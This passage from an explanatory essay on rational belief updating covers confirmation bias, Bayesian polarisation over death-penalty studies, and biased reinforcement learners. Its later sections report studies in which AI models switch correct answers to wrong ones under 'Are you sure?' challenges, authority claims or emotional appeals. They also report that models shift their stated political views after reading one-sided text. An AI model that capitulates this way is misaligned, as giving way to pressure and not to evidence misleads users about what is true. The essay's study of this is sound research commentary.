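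People can also end up with more alternative explanations for evidence they doubt than for evidence they accept. Kelly imagines a state that has the death penalty and a lower murder rate than a neighbouring state without it. Someone who believes that the death penalty deters murder takes this as support and looks no further, while a sceptic looks for another explanation and may find a good one. The sceptic should then give the figures less weight, because how strongly evidence supports a claim depends on which alternative explanations one knows about. Scientists also spend more effort on results that their theories don't explain, and Kelly doubts that this is unreasonable.

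Kelly concludes that people who don't know about this process can reasonably trust the evidence they end up with, but that people who do know should be less confident in their long-held views. If the recruiter knows how common such flaws are and how many she misses when she skims, she can estimate that four of her nine supporting studies and one of the six opposing ones have flaws she missed. Correcting for those leaves five studies on each side.

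### Moving apart on the same evidence

Even two people who examine everything equally carefully can rightly move apart. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give an example about the death penalty. Alice is 80% sure that it deters murder, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. Bob gives deterrence 20% and thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe in it. Both assume that studies usually find the truth when the experts are right, and that researchers' bias makes the results a coin toss when the experts are wrong:

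| What is true | Chance that a study finds deterrence | Chance of one study for, then one against |
|---|---|---|
| It deters, and experts think so | 90% | 9% |
| It deters, but experts think not | 50% | 25% |
| It doesn't deter, but experts think so | 50% | 25% |
| It doesn't deter, and experts think not | 10% | 9% |

They then read one study on each side. For Alice, the chance of this pair is 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.218 if the death penalty deters, and 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.122 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so her confidence rises from 80% to 88%. For Bob the two probabilities are swapped, so his confidence falls from 20% to 12%. They move in opposite directions because both treat the conflicting studies as evidence that the experts are wrong, but they disagree about what the experts think.

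More studies of this kind wouldn't make Alice and Bob agree. If the results stayed evenly split forever, Alice would settle at 94% and Bob at 6%. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* concludes more generally that ideally rational people can still polarise even when they share an endless stream of evidence. A survey of experts would help Alice and Bob much more. If it showed that most experts believe in deterrence, a long run of evenly split studies would lead them both to conclude that the experts are wrong and the death penalty doesn't deter.

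This kind of divergence requires a second uncertain factor that affects the evidence, such as expert opinion. If the evidence depends only on the claim, and people agree on how it does, their beliefs must all move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues generated random problems with a suitable second factor and found divergence in about 5% to 12% of them. They don't claim that people in the real death penalty study reasoned like Alice and Bob.

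The researchers also tested whether people diverge when they should. Participants saw how common four diseases were, then read two conflicting test results and judged which class of disease a patient had. In one condition, the result that supported their first judgement pointed to a common disease and the other result to a rare one, so they should have become more certain. When also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of participants became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain. Some people seem to update their beliefs as they should, but many don't.

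Standard rational models like this one can't explain the foreseeable shifts that Dorst describes. Alice's shift is different because the three possible outcomes, weighted by their chances, average 80%, which is where she started. Two studies in favour would have taken her to 96%, and two against would have taken her to 54%.

### When biased learning pays

Alice has no bias, but in some conditions a biased learner earns more than an unbiased one. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, simulated learners that chose repeatedly between two options and saw the results of both. Some learned faster from results that favoured their choice. The learners also made random slips, with a frequency that depended on how far apart they rated the options:

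chance of choosing the higher-rated option = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/noise))

Suppose the options pay 1 with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. An unbiased learner eventually rates them about right, so the gap between its ratings is about 0.30. With noise at 0.3, one of the levels used in the simulations, it picks the better option 73% of the time. If a learner has rates of 0.35 for favourable results and 0.15 for unfavourable ones, its ratings eventually average about 0.77 and 0.23. Both ratings are wrong, but the gap between them is 0.54, so the learner picks the better option about 86% of the time.

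Across many pairs of options, the best biased learners earned 1.6% to 5.5% more than learners who averaged all past results, depending on the noise level. Lefebvre and colleagues chose the best bias for each level after seeing the results, which a real learner can't do.

The benefit disappears when choices contain no noise, and averaging then earns about 0.2% more. It also disappears when choices are nearly random, because the learning method then makes little difference.

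Too much bias is worse than none, because the learner can get stuck on the wrong option. For a learner that always picks the option it rates higher, this becomes possible when the ratio of its two learning rates exceeds:

critical ratio = √(odds that the better option pays / odds that the worse one pays)

If the options give a reward with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, and the critical ratio is 1.5. One study that Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimated people's ratio at about 3. A learner with that ratio who has settled on the worse option rates it at 0.67 and the better one at 0.33, and will usually keep choosing the worse one for a long time.

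Most importantly for the recruiter, the benefit depends on what feedback the learner gets. When simulated learners saw only the results of their own choices, learning faster from good results still helped if both options rarely gave good results. It did harm if both usually did, because the bias pushed both ratings towards their maximum and narrowed the gap between them. People can also make many important decisions slowly enough to avoid slips, and then they don't need a bias to protect them.

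Groups can partly make up for what each member doesn't see. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024) simulated groups whose members saw one another's choices and results. A ratio of 3 usually raised earnings. It didn't for lone learners when rewards were moderately common, or for groups of fewer than four when rewards were very common. Averaged over conditions like these, the best ratio was between 2 and 3.

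With options that paid 90% and 70% of the time, the average chance of choosing the better option at the end was:

| Ratio of learning rates | Group of two | Group of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 85% | 84% |
| 9 | 69% | 87% |

In groups of five, a ratio of 3 raised the figure to 95%. Strongly biased pairs often split, with one member doing well and the other badly. In larger groups, someone was more likely to be trying the option the others neglected. More exploration also prevented the split, although small biased groups still did worse than unbiased ones when rewards were very common.

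These simulations support a mild bias in learners who make hasty choices and see plenty of results from the options they reject, but not in a recruiter who never sees how the people she turns away perform.

### AI models that give way

AI models can give up their answers too easily as well as hold on to them too firmly. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model by challenging their answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?", claiming authority or making an emotional appeal. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but corrected a wrong answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

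According to the formula for reflection, questioning at these rates raises accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the model's initial answers are right, which is what guessing achieves on questions with four options. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because there are many wrong answers to switch to and only one right one.

A user's doubt, like a colleague's sincere objection, can be evidence that an answer is wrong, but it is usually weak evidence. If users ask "Are you sure?" twice as often after wrong answers as after right ones, a model that was 80% sure of its answer should keep it but lower its confidence to 67%. In the experiment, the researchers questioned right and wrong answers alike, as a devil's advocate would, so the questioning carried no information about whether an answer was right.

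Stronger models can do much better. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 correct answers to 174 after being asked "Are you sure?", correcting seven mistakes and changing two right answers to wrong ones. Another model in the same test fell from 133 to 67. Changing an answer because of a good argument is different from changing it because someone expressed doubt, so *Who Flips?* (2026) challenges correct answers from seven frontier models with coherent arguments for wrong ones.

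### Beliefs that drift

Models can also change their views when nobody challenges them. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) opens by reporting that Grok 4 changed its stance on more than a quarter of political questions after being "trained on" 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. That description is misleading, even though the article is by the first author of the underlying paper, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put the texts in the model's context, the material it reads before answering, and did not retrain it. Half the authors and topics they used were progressive, and 80,000 words was the maximum length.

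After in-depth reading, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models searched for material and summarised it, the figures were 10.8% and 1.7%. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its positions after debating another model about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. Grok 4 and GPT-5 are 2025 models, well behind today's best.

A changed position isn't necessarily a mistake. Most of these questions have no agreed answer, and some answers would probably vary if one asked again. The direction of the changes is more worrying, because reading consistently moved the models' stated beliefs towards the politics of the text. Anyone who knew which book a model was about to read could predict which way its stated beliefs would move. A coherent Bayesian who knew that the book was one-sided would already have allowed for that. Kelly gives the example of someone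 whose only informant about a man named Leopold passes on only unfavourable facts. Thinking badly of Leopold is reasonable until one learns how the informant chooses what to report.

The models also seemed to respond to more than the arguments on each question. Geng and colleagues hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each topic, but this did not consistently reduce the shifts. Their measure of relevance was crude, so some relevant arguments may have remained.

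Drift may have the same cause as the failure of the agents that kept following a dead end. In both cases, the text already in front of the model seems to influence it more than its value as evidence justifies. If so, making models generally less or more likely to change course would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

### Tested or merely undisturbed

Whether a learner should keep an assumption depends on why it has lasted. If a true assumption always passes a test and a false one passes half the time, five independent passes multiply the odds that the assumption is true by 32. But if a false assumption would pass as often as a true one, as with the recruiter's twenty projects, no number of passes changes those odds.

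A practical way to tell the difference is to ask what result would have counted against the assumption and whether the learner would have seen it. Two studies against deterrence would have taken Alice down to 54%, and she would have seen them. The recruiter who stopped hiring can say what result would have counted against the assumption, but had no way to see it without hiring.

It also matters which alternative the test could have supported. The overconfident manager's belief had passed many tests that could have revealed other errors, but none that could have revealed the one he was making.

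If a learner's assumption has passed tests that could have exposed the suspected error, the learner can answer "Are you sure?" by citing those tests. It needs to reconsider only if the challenger offers new evidence, an explanation it hasn't considered, or a reason to think that things have changed. If it has no such tests, it should run one when the stakes justify the effort. A model, for example, can redo a calculation or look up a source. Until it has the result, the lack of a test is a reason to be less certain, but not to adopt the opposite belief.
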